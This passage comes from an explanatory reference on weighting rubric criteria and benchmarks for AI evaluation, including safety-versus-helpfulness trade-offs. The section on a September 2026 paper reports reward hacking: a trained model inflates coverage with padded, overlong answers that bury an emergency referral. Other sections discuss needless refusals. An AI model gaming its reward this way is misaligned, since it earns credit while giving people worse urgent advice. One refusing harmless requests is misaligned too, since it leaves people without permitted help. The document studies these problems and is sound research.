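A builder can also put related criteria into a group that earns points only if the answer meets all of them. This makes sense when the parts are of little use separately, such as recognising an emergency and telling the user where to go. An answer that meets four of a group's five criteria earns nothing for them, so it can lose all the group's points through one mistake by the judge. The points from different groups are still added together, so success on one group can make up for failure on another.

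Many rubrics already contain such groups, written as single criteria. One in *PRBench* gives 10 points only if the response states all four steps of a plan. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split criteria like this into their parts and regraded the same medical answers. Scores on the affected conversations moved by up to 15.9 points. Splitting criteria that required all their parts moved scores in the opposite direction from splitting criteria that required any one part. The ranking of the six models tested did not change.

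*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a paper from September 2026, tested what happens when a developer trains a model on groups instead of a plain sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. They kept the criteria and the training algorithm fixed, varied only how the marks were combined, and ran each version three times. They measured coverage, which is the ordinary HealthBench score, and appropriateness, which is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

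| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, with the criteria word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating of the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

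Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

The researchers also found the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Under the weighted sum, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore drop the advice, name an item and still increase its reward. When the same criteria were in groups, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3 points.

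Tripling the critical weights didn't help, perhaps because only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical. Even after tripling, these would have held less than half of the positive points if all the criteria had started with equal weights. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The paper's method, ProRubric, rewrites each rubric as two to five groups and gives each group a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". A response loses all credit for a group if its failure clause applies.

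A version of ProRubric with partial credit scored 36.3 on appropriateness, and a single overall rating did as well as the groups, so the results don't show that groups must be all-or-nothing. In all these versions, the judge never scores a criterion alone and adds it to the total. Every version also stayed well below the untrained model. A language model measured appropriateness, though it agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another. The effect also depends on the subject. Grouping the original criteria recovered little in science, and the weighted sum improved appropriateness in writing.

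*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had attributed a similar reversal to rubrics that leave out important failures. Both explanations are probably right, since Farrow and colleagues showed how much rubrics leave out, and the September experiment showed that the rule for combining marks matters even when the criteria stay the same. These findings concern models trained on a rubric. A weighted sum may be less misleading as a test of a model that never trained on the rubric, because that model could not have learned which points are easy to earn.

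### Criteria that depend on one another

In a group, every criterion depends on every other. The method of Lv and colleagues, which reduces credit when a prerequisite is missing, handles one-way dependencies. For each prompt, it starts with a graph whose arrows run from criteria to the ones that depend on them. For example, a prerequisite arrow runs from "gets the facts right" to "uses evidence", and an activation arrow runs from "gives medical advice" to the penalty for leaving out a disclaimer.

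The judge's marks can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the method treats them as probabilities. It multiplies each dependent mark by a factor for every arrow that points to it:

adjusted mark = own mark × [q + (1 − q) × r]

Here q is the adjusted mark of the criterion at the start of the arrow, and r is the share of credit kept if that criterion fails. As before, r is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one, and it is 0 for an activation arrow. Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for using evidence but 0.3 for getting the facts right. With a strong prerequisite, the mark for evidence becomes 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. An all-or-nothing rule would cut it to 0, and a plain sum would leave it at 0.9.

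On 500 HealthBench conversations, the model that Lv and colleagues trained scored 62.9 with the graph, 56.7 with the plain sum and 54.6 with the all-or-nothing rule. It scored 55.8 when the graph's arrows were placed at random, so the gain came from having the right dependencies and not just from reducing credit. A simpler fix, writing the conditions into the criteria themselves and using a plain sum, raised the average over three benchmarks by 3.5 points, compared with 6.2 for the graph.

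The method relies on a correct graph. Two people checked 180 arrows and found 91.7% valid, but they did not look for missing ones. The method also can't represent alternatives, such as two treatments when the answer needs to recommend only one. *MBABench-2.0* drops criteria that don't apply to a task and shares their weight among the others in the same category, so the category's total stays the same.

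### Whether anything should make up for a safety failure

The case against letting strengths offset failures is strongest for single answers. A clear list of possible causes does not help someone having a heart attack if the answer doesn't send them to hospital. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes the same argument about clinical protocols, where other advice cannot make up for a missed decision about urgency.

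One argument against a veto is that "safety failure" covers everything from a missing disclaimer to a fatal dose, and a veto that suits the second is too harsh for the first. Another is that refusing to help can also do harm. If nothing can make up for an unsafe answer, a model that refuses every medical question may score higher than one that helps thousands of patients and makes one mistake. People accept trade-offs between safety and other goals elsewhere, for example when they decide how much to pay for a safety feature.

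A veto on single answers doesn't settle how to compare models, because averaging over prompts still lets a model's good answers make up for its unsafe ones. In the two-model example, model A is safe on 98% of prompts and model B on 90%. With equal weights, B wins despite giving five times as many unsafe answers, even if those answers earn nothing for being helpful.

To prevent greater helpfulness from making up for worse safety, a builder could compare models on safety first and use helpfulness only to break ties. Any difference in safety would then outweigh any difference in helpfulness. A model that passes 981 of 1,000 safety prompts would beat one that passes 980, however much more helpful the second is, even though a one-prompt difference could easily be a judge's mistake. Since exact ties are rare, helpfulness would almost never count.

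Treating small differences as ties can leave no overall winner. Suppose models within one percentage point on safety count as tied, and helpfulness breaks ties. Three models have safety rates of 98.0%, 97.2% and 96.4% and helpfulness rates of 60%, 70% and 80%. The second beats the first on helpfulness, the third beats the second on helpfulness, and the first beats the third on safety.

A minimum pass rate avoids this circle. If a model must be safe on at least 95% of prompts to qualify, A qualifies and B does not, and the weights rank only the qualifying models. A minimum still involves a trade-off, because a model at 94.9% is excluded however helpful it is, while a rise from 95% to 99% counts only as much as the safety weight allows. The builder therefore needs a reason for choosing 95%, such as an estimate of how much harm the remaining 5% of answers would do.

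## When different weights produce different rankings

Choosing weights carefully would be wasted effort if they rarely changed which model ranked first. Psychologists who study prediction have argued since the 1970s that exact weights seldom matter and that equal weights are usually good enough.

### The case for equal weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of predicting outcomes from test scores, grades and similar information. One was human judgement. The others were weighted sums of standardised scores, with weights that were random in size but had the correct sign, equal, or fitted to past cases by regression. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the real outcomes in three of the examples.

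| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all three examples and the regression weights in two. Regression needs a lot of data to do better than equal weights, and Dawes suggests it may take 15 or 20 cases per criterion. The diagnosis example had 861 patients for 11 scores, while the grades example had only 90 students for 10.

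Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains why the exact weights matter so little. Suppose a single standardised criterion predicts an outcome best with a weight of 0.9, which explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in the outcome. Using 0.8 instead lowers this share by only the square of the error, 0.1², or one percentage point.

With two criteria, the loss also depends on their correlation, r. If the analyst sets one weight 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, Wainer's formula gives a loss of 0.02 × (1 − r). The loss is 1 percentage point when r is 0.5 and 3.6 points when r is −0.8.

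### Why the correlation between criteria matters

Wainer limits the argument to cases where a higher score on every criterion points toward a better outcome and the criteria correlate positively with one another. Dawes limits it to criteria that do not correlate negatively.

The second condition matters just as much for ranking models. Suppose one builder gives two standardised criteria the weights a₁ and a₂, and another builder gives them b₁ and b₂. The correlation between the two builders' total scores is:

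correlation = [a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + r(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)] / √[(a₁² + a₂² + 2ra₁a₂)(b₁² + b₂² + 2rb₁b₂)]

If the scores are not standardised, each weight must first be multiplied by the standard deviation of its criterion.

Suppose one builder uses weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and the other uses 0.75 and 0.25. If r is 0.5, the numerator is 0.75 and the denominator is 0.78, so the totals correlate at 0.96. The table gives the correlation for other values of r, along with the share of model pairs that both builders would put in the same order if scores were normally distributed.

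| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the totals | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 85% |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 77% |
| −0.8 | 0.55 | 69% |

The builders rarely disagree about which of two models is better when models that do well on one criterion also do well on the other. If models that do well on one criterion tend to do badly on the other, the builders disagree about almost a third of the pairs, even though their weights are no further apart than before.

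Most of Dawes's examples also have a known outcome, which a safety score lacks. Once students have grades, researchers can check how well a set of weights predicted them. No later measurement shows how much safety should count relative to helpfulness, because those weights express what somebody values. Schoemaker and Waid came closer to testing values when they compared weights with people's own choices between college applicants. Equal weights did clearly worse than the others in that comparison.

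Dawes and Wainer both recommend equal weights even when no outcome can be measured. One of Dawes's examples is the Denver police's choice of a new bullet in the 1970s. Ballistics experts rated bullets on their stopping power, their likelihood of causing serious injury, and their danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The bullet that scored highest had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and all sides accepted it.

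This was a good outcome, and any weights would have favoured the new bullet over the old one because it was better on every count. Dawes notes that eight bullets were left after removing those that some other bullet beat on every count. The weights did matter in choosing among these eight, because that choice meant trading stopping power against harm. The ratings for injury and harm to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights on the three criteria gave two-thirds of the total weight to what was nearly a single concern.

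### A banking benchmark with other weights

Few AI benchmarks report what happens to their rankings under other weights. Lau and colleagues did this for BankerToolBench, where the weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 come from bankers' professional judgment. They ranked the same nine models with three other scales and compared each ranking with the original.

| Change to the weights | Kendall's tau | Largest move |
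|---|---|---|
| All criteria equal | 0.944 | 1 place |
| 1, 2, 4 and 6 | 1 | None |
| 1, 9, 25 and 100 | 1 | None |
| One of the six categories tripled | 0.944 for four categories, 1 for two | 1 place |

Nine models make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.944 means that exactly one pair swapped places. GPT-5.4 came first every time, and whenever tripling a category's weight changed the ranking, the pair that swapped was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 53.6% and 53.2% with the original weights.

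The order of that pair was doubtful anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lower average but did better than Gemini on 54% of the tasks. When Lau and colleagues simulated the judge's mistakes 500 times, the two models swapped places in 6.8% of the simulations.

The rest of the ranking is stable mainly because the models' scores differ so much that different weights could hardly reverse their order. The scores run from 29.4% to 58.1%, and GPT-5.2 did better than Grok 4 on 98% of the tasks.

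However, the test is less demanding than it sounds, because a small category stays small even when its weight is tripled. In a sample of 1,356 criteria that bankers graded by hand, only 11 concerned risk and compliance. If all criteria started with equal weight, tripling the weight of those 11 would raise the category's share from 0.8% to 2.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 led all the models on risk and compliance and on presentation, so a reader who cared mostly about these could reasonably put it first. The results show that moderate disagreements among bankers leave the ranking nearly unchanged, but they don't show that every user would agree with it.

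### The mix of prompts is also a set of weights

A type of prompt gains weight when a benchmark includes more prompts of that type, just as a goal gains weight when a rubric has more criteria for it. If every prompt counts equally, each type's weight is its share of the prompts.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell how urgently a person needs medical care. The models read descriptions of symptoms and chose one of four levels of urgency. The main score is their accuracy on 527 cases that have one clear answer.

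| Correct level | Cases | Share of the score | Share with equal levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 77 | 15% | 25% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 110 | 21% | 25% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 78 | 15% | 25% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 262 | 50% | 25% |

Emergencies make up half the score because of where the cases came from. The researchers combined five existing datasets, and 188 of the 262 emergencies are from the part of HealthBench about emergency referrals. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would therefore get 50% of the cases right, slightly below the 53.3% of the lowest-scoring model, Llama 3.3 70B. If each level had a quarter of the weight, the same program would score 25%.

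Linzmayer and colleagues recalculated the ranking with equal weights for the four levels. Every model's accuracy fell. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.818, so 6 of the 66 pairs of models changed order. The largest move was three places. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama stayed last.

Leaving out a dataset could change the ranking even more. Without the 180 clear cases from posts on a Reddit medical forum, tau fell to 0.758 and GPT-5-mini dropped from third to eighth. Its accuracy barely changed, from 78.0% to about 77.8% according to the published results for each dataset, but five models that had done worse on the forum posts improved by 3 to 9 points and passed it. So how good GPT-5-mini looks depends partly on how much a reader cares about informal messages from real patients. Removing any of the three smallest datasets changed the order of only one pair.

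The ranking also depends on the form of the question. In the results so far, the models picked a level from a list. In a second test on the same cases, they replied as they would to a user, and a judge model rated how urgent the advice sounded. The replies tended to sound less urgent than the levels the models had picked. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth in the first test to first in the second, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from first to sixth. Averaging the two tests would mean choosing a weight for each, and a reader who wants to know how a chatbot will respond to the public might reasonably give the second test most of the weight.

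Builders can choose the mix of prompts deliberately instead of accepting whatever data they have. Lau and colleagues asked 193 current and former bankers how often they did each kind of work and how long it took, then used the answers to set target shares for the tasks in BankerToolBench. They rescaled the two ratings and added them instead of multiplying frequency by duration, so the shares don't exactly match bankers' working hours.

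The mix matters less in BankerToolBench than in AcuityBench, at least for first place. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 60.3% to 58.8% on client and marketing materials but lost by 49.0% to 57.5% on financial modelling. In a benchmark of only these two kinds of task, Claude would win only if marketing had more than about 85% of the weight.

### Whether safety and helpfulness pull apart

The equal-weights argument is weakest if safer models also tend to be less helpful. One reason to expect this is that a model that refuses more requests will comply with fewer harmful ones but may also refuse more harmless ones.

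*FORTRESS* (2025) tests both. It pairs each harmful request related to national security and public safety with a harmless request on a similar topic. Scale Labs says each harmful request has its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer gives usable help to a wrongdoer. The results below are for four older models, and lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Model | Risk score (out of 100) | Needless refusal score (out of 100) |
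|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

The two columns put the models in exactly opposite orders, and the scores correlate at about −0.8. Four models are too few for a reliable estimate, and these four were probably chosen for the paper's summary to illustrate the trade-off.

Even here, not every change of weights changes which model comes first. In a weighted sum of the two scores, OpenAI's o1 comes first whenever safety has between about 0.09 and 0.68 of the weight. Claude comes first above that range and DeepSeek-R1 below it. o1 does well because it scores only 7.6 points lower than Claude on safety and 16.6 points higher on avoiding needless refusals. The upper limit of o1's range is close to the safety weight of 0.71 at which models A and B tie.

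The public leaderboard for this test gives needless refusals no weight. Scale AI ranks models only by risk score and shows the refusal score in parentheses, so a model that refused every request would top the list.

Other results show no trade-off. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published six models' scores on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark. Two of the benchmark's five tests are HarmBench, which measures whether models resist harmful requests, and XSTest, which checks for needless refusals. Scores on these two tests have a correlation of only 0.08. However, all six models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on XSTest, while their HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. Because the XSTest scores vary so little, the low correlation is weak evidence that there is no trade-off.

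AcuityBench tested 12 newer models in April 2026. A model can err by being too cautious, such as by sending someone with a cold to hospital, or by not being cautious enough. Among the eight most accurate models, those that make more of one error tend to make fewer of the other, as would be expected if they differed only in caution. The correlation between the two error rates is −0.76. Across all 12 models, it is only −0.14, because weak models tend to make many errors of both kinds.

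That second figure is partly due to arithmetic. If two models have the same overall accuracy, one can make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other. But readers who compare leading models are usually in this position, because the models have similar totals and a lead on one criterion tends to come with a deficit on another. So even if there is a positive correlation across a wide range of models, the weights may still matter among the leading ones.

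Accuracy in AcuityBench also gives the two kinds of error equal weight, which many doctors would dispute. Linzmayer and colleagues point out that advice that is not urgent enough can delay care for serious conditions, while overly urgent advice can crowd emergency departments. Claude Opus 4.7 gave overly urgent advice in 7.7% of cases and advice that was not urgent enough in 7.1%, compared with 18.2% and 2.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If underestimating urgency counts k times as much as overestimating it, the models tie when 7.7 + 7.1k = 18.2 + 2.5k, or k = 2.3. Anyone who thinks that underestimating urgency is more than 2.3 times as bad should rank Gemini first, and including the other ten models doesn't change this result.

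Comparing a model before and after safety training is another way to examine the trade-off. Loye and colleagues made this comparison for training with their rubrics, measuring average risk on four agent-safety tests and usefulness on a tool-use test.

| Model | Risk before and after | Usefulness before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 → 15.9 | 83.7 → 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 → 24.8 | 85.3 → 82.5 |
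| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 → 28.2 | 68.4 → 71.0 |

Training with rubrics made both Qwen models safer but slightly less useful, while GLM-4.7-Flash improved on both measures. Qwen3-8B's risk fell by 36.8 points and its usefulness by 4.2, so the untrained version would rank higher only if safety had less than about a tenth of the weight. Training Qwen3-8B on examples of safe behaviour instead left it with a risk of 39.1 and a usefulness of 57.6, both worse than with rubrics.

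A better model or training method can improve both safety and helpfulness. The two conflict mainly in comparisons between models of similar ability whose developers chose different levels of caution. Changing the weights is most likely to change the winner in those comparisons.

### One safety index under three sets of weights

Weights can also matter when every criterion is about safety, because published indices often average different risks. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, for example, averages six tests, including one of whether models answer virology questions that could help someone do harm and one of overconfidence on difficult academic questions. In a plain average of scores on a common scale, ten points less overconfidence offsets ten points more risk on the virology test.

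AIR-Bench, an index hosted by Stanford, tests whether models refuse requests that regulations and company policies treat as risky. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published eight models' scores in each of four areas, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is safer.

| Model | System and operational risks | Content safety | Societal risks | Legal and rights-related risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
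| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The published averages match a plain mean, so each area has a weight of 0.25. Other weights are easy to defend. A company whose staff use a model only to draft text might leave out system and operational risks, which include hacking and automated decisions, and weight the other three areas equally. A school might care most about violent, sexual and self-harm content, so it might give content safety a weight of 0.6 and divide the rest equally among the other areas. The totals below were calculated for this reference from the published area scores, with each model's rank in parentheses.

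| Model | Equal weights | Without system and operational risks | Content safety at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.928 (1) | 0.910 (2) | 0.882 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.903 (2) | 0.933 (1) | 0.892 (1) |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.790 (3) | 0.850 (3) | 0.799 (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.735 (4) | 0.767 (4) | 0.733 (5) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.710 (5) | 0.763 (5) | 0.743 (4) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.550 (6) | 0.637 (6) | 0.583 (6) |
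| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.480 (7) | 0.547 (7) | 0.508 (7) |
| Grok 4 | 0.405 (8) | 0.440 (8) | 0.454 (8) |

Both alternatives put Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5's lead with equal weights comes entirely from system and operational risks, where it is 0.17 ahead. Claude is slightly ahead on content safety and societal risks, and the two tie on legal risks. The two models tie overall when content safety has half the total weight and the other three areas split the rest equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also tie with each other at that point. The area scores are rounded to two decimals, so these break-even weights are approximate.

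In 23 of the 28 pairs of models, one model scores higher than the other in all four areas, so no set of positive weights could reverse their order.

Of the other five pairs, three would swap only if system and operational risks had more than 0.7 of the weight, with the rest split equally among the other areas. Scores across areas tend to rise and fall together, as the equal-weights argument requires. For example, scores for system risks and content safety correlate at 0.89.

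Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the one without system risks is 0.93, nearly as high as the lowest value for BankerToolBench. In BankerToolBench the only swap was between third and fourth place, but here removing system risks changes which model comes first. Tau counts how many pairs change order but ignores where they are in the ranking, so a high value is of little use to someone who will choose only the top model.

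None of the three sets of weights can account for needless refusals, because AIR-Bench rewards refusing risky requests and has no area for refusing harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score however the four areas were weighted.

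## How to test and report a rubric's weights

Most pairs of models on AIR-Bench keep their order under any positive weights, but the order of the top two depends on the weights. An evaluator can find all such pairs before anyone chooses the weights, because the calculation uses only each model's score on each criterion.

### Checking for dominance

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) defines the relation this way for accuracy and efficiency, and uses the term "Pareto frontier" for the set of models that no other model dominates. A model that dominates another gets a higher total under any positive weights, so the evaluator can rank the two without choosing weights.

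Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is safer and B is more helpful. But model C from the rescaling example passes 50% of prompts on safety and 70% on helpfulness, and B dominates it. C can't come first under any positive weights, so the evaluator can drop it straight away.

Both situations occur in a test of AI judges. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied language models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then rule the actions safe or unsafe. Their overall score penalises three faults. The first, with a weight of 0.4, is flipping verdicts when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning, beyond the flips that occur when the same prompt is run again. The other two, each with a weight of 0.3, are moving the wrong way when the policy becomes more lenient and having a large share of flips on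 clear-cut cases. None of the judges moved the wrong way, so the score compares them only on the other two faults.

| Judge | Extra flips, main policy | Share of flips on clear cases, main policy | Extra flips, second policy | Share of flips on clear cases, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9% | 16% | 6.1% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.8% | 26% | 0.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 29% | 4.3% | 17% |

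The table omits Gemini 3 Flash because, with unreadable verdicts, the researchers could give only a range for its extra flips. With the main policy, GPT-5.4-mini dominates the other two judges and Claude Haiku dominates DeepSeek, so any positive weights produce the same order. With the second policy, no judge dominates another, so the order depends on the weights.

Dominance covers only the criteria in the rubric, which may leave out something important, such as needless refusals. If the scores are averages over narrower criteria, a model can lead on every average and still lose if the weights within one of them change. And a model that no other model dominates may still not rank first under any weights. For example, a model that passes 93% of prompts on safety and 70% on helpfulness beats A only if the weight on safety is below 0.67, and B only if that weight is above 0.77, so it never beats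 both.

### Finding the break-even weight

When neither model dominates, the evaluator can calculate the weight at which they tie. If safety has a weight of w, A scores 0.98w + 0.60(1 − w) and B scores 0.90w + 0.80(1 − w). The two are equal when 0.08w = 0.20(1 − w), which gives w = 5/7, or about 0.714. For any two models that each lead on one of two criteria:

break-even weight of criterion 1 = d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

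Here d₁ is one model's lead on criterion 1 and d₂ is the other model's lead on criterion 2.

The evaluator then needs to know whether reasonable people would choose safety weights on both sides of 0.714. If every expert gives safety a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, B wins despite their disagreement. If one expert chooses 0.5 and another chooses 0.9, their weights produce different winners, and the evaluator should report that.

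People may find it easier to judge cases than weights. On 1,000 prompts, A gives 80 fewer unsafe answers than B, and B gives 200 fewer unhelpful ones than A. Anyone who would accept more than 2.5 extra unhelpful answers to prevent one unsafe answer should therefore choose A.

Errors in the pass rates make the break-even weight uncertain too. If each pass rate came from 500 prompts and the errors were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.81. An expert with a safety weight of 0.75 then couldn't be sure that A was the better choice.

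Among the judges tested with the second policy, which one comes first depends on how much a point of extra flips counts relative to a point of flips on clear cases. Under the published weights, this ratio is 1.33 and DeepSeek comes first. Claude Haiku would come first at ratios above about 2.9, and GPT-5.4-mini at ratios below about 0.56. The lower figure is rough because it depends on a one-point difference between rounded percentages. Weng and colleagues list their fixed weights as a limitation.

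With three or more criteria, two models tie when w₁d₁ + … + wₘdₘ = 0, where dᵢ is now the first model's score on criterion i minus the second's. Many sets of weights satisfy this equation. An evaluator can vary one weight and keep the others in the same proportion to each other, but this leaves most possible sets of weights untested.

### Drawing weights at random

To test the rest, the evaluator can draw thousands of sets of weights at random, rank the models under each set, and report how often each model ranks first. With two criteria and a uniform draw, every safety weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A ranks first whenever the safety weight is above 5/7, which happens in about 29% of draws, and B ranks first in the other 71%. With 10,000 draws, the margin of error on these percentages is at most about one percentage point.

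The result depends on how the evaluator draws the weights. For m criteria, the evaluator can draw m − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, sort them, and use the gaps from 0 through the sorted numbers to 1 as weights. The numbers 0.35 and 0.80, for example, give weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Drawing each weight separately and dividing by the total produces too many sets of nearly equal weights, and A would then win only 20% of the time.

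The 29% is the share of weights under which A wins, not the probability that A is better. It depends on which weights the evaluator permits, and rises to 57% if safety must weigh at least as much as helpfulness. It also depends on the scale. If the evaluator draws swing weights, which apply to the ranges between the two models' scores, the share is 50%. A uniform draw is therefore an assumption about what people might value, and the evaluator has to say which scale it applies to.

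### Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis

Decision analysts have a general version of this test, called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, designed it for groups whose members have not stated their preferences. The analyst works backwards, finding the weights that would make each option the best. The method gives three results for each option:

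- The acceptability index measures how many different weightings put the option first. With a uniform draw, it is 29% for A when B is the only rival.
- The central weight vector is the average of those weightings and describes a typical supporter of the option. A's typical supporter gives safety a weight of 0.86.
- The confidence factor is the chance that the option really is best at its central weights, given the uncertainty in the scores. A's is above 99% if each pass rate comes from 500 prompts, but only about 83% if each comes from 50.

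*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies the method to rankings of countries. Tervonen and Lahdelma's *Implementing stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (2007) describes how to carry it out by simulation.

*SMAA-2*, a later version by Lahdelma and Salminen (2001), covers every rank. The table again uses a uniform draw and adds model D, which passes 96% of prompts on safety and 72% on helpfulness.

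| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 14% | 71% |
| B | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| D | 29% | 71% | 0% |

D never comes last, so it is a natural compromise. Adding D halves the share of weights under which A comes first, but A still beats B under the same 29% of weights. Evaluators should therefore also report how often each model beats each of the others.

An analyst who knows something about people's preferences can draw weights from a narrower range. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) describes doing this using a person's comparisons between options they know well. If an expert prefers D to B, only safety weights above 4/7 are consistent with that choice, and A beats B under two-thirds of those weights. If the expert also prefers A to D, the weight must be above 6/7, and A beats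 B under every remaining weight, so the expert has settled the comparison between A and B without naming a weight.

Analysts usually treat all the remaining sets of weights as equally likely, but Arcidiacono and colleagues point out that this may be wrong. Their method uses the person's answers to find a reference set of weights and assigns lower probability to sets further from it.

### What small changes to the weights miss

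Some papers call a ranking robust after testing only weights close to their own. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which scores industries on their potential to be transformed by AI, changes each weight by at most 0.05. People who disagree about priorities can easily differ by more than that. In 10,000 draws, no two of its five main industries swapped places more than 5% of the time, and the paper concludes that the data determine the order, not "weighting choices within reasonable bounds".

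Suppose a builder gives safety and helpfulness equal weights and then changes the safety weight by up to a tenth of its value. The weight stays between 0.45 and 0.55, and B wins every time. This shows that it doesn't matter whether the builder meant 0.50 or 0.53, but it doesn't cover someone who would give safety 0.75. If the builder had started at 0.70, the same test would have run from 0.63 to 0.77, and the winner would have changed within that range. The test mostly measures how far the starting weight is from the break-even weight, which the evaluator can calculate directly.

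A wider test can still omit weights that some readers would choose. *MoMHa* (2026) presents a method for tuning the software around a language model for accuracy, safety and cost. It ranks 14 variants using accuracy weights from 0.4 to 0.7 and several other formulas, including a dominance count, which needs no weights. The paper's method came first every time on synthetic tasks and in the top three on real-world ones. Trying other formulas is useful because a weighted sum may be unsuitable. But the test doesn't cover readers who would give accuracy a weight below 0.4.

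High agreement between rankings can also be misread. In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored rewritten explanations of upsetting events on four qualities, which they weighted equally. They then tried 200 random sets of weights, drawing each weight between 0.1 and 0.5 before rescaling. The correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.93, which they take as support for equal weights. But if nearly any weights give the same order, the result is no reason to prefer equal ones. They also ranked individual texts, which may differ more in quality than leading AI models do.

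An average can hide large changes in the ranks of individual items. *PECR* (2026), which ranks network security flaws by which to fix first, tests its weights by drawing random alternatives from three ranges around them. With the widest range, a typical ranking kept nine of the original top ten, but one of those ten stayed in the top ten in only 57.9% of draws. For this reason, *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026), on ratings of navigation systems, reports each system's range of ranks alongside Kendall's tau.

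Disagreement about the weights is the best guide to how widely to vary them. If experts' safety weights run from 0.5 to 0.9, the test should cover at least that range.

### Testing the weights themselves

These tests show whether the weights matter, but not whether they are any good. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose two measures that compare a rubric's weights with a panel's view of which criteria are essential. Each panel member votes on every criterion, and the votes give its content validity ratio:

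CVRᵢ = (nᵢ − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the size of the panel and nᵢ is the number of members who consider criterion i essential. The ratio is 1 if everyone does and −1 if nobody does. A criterion with a ratio above 0 counts as essential.

Ordering calibration measures whether the weights put the criteria in the same order as the panel. It is the Spearman rank correlation between the sizes of the weights and the content validity ratios. If there are no ties, this is:

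ordering calibration = 1 − 6(g₁² + … + gₘ²) / [m(m² − 1)]

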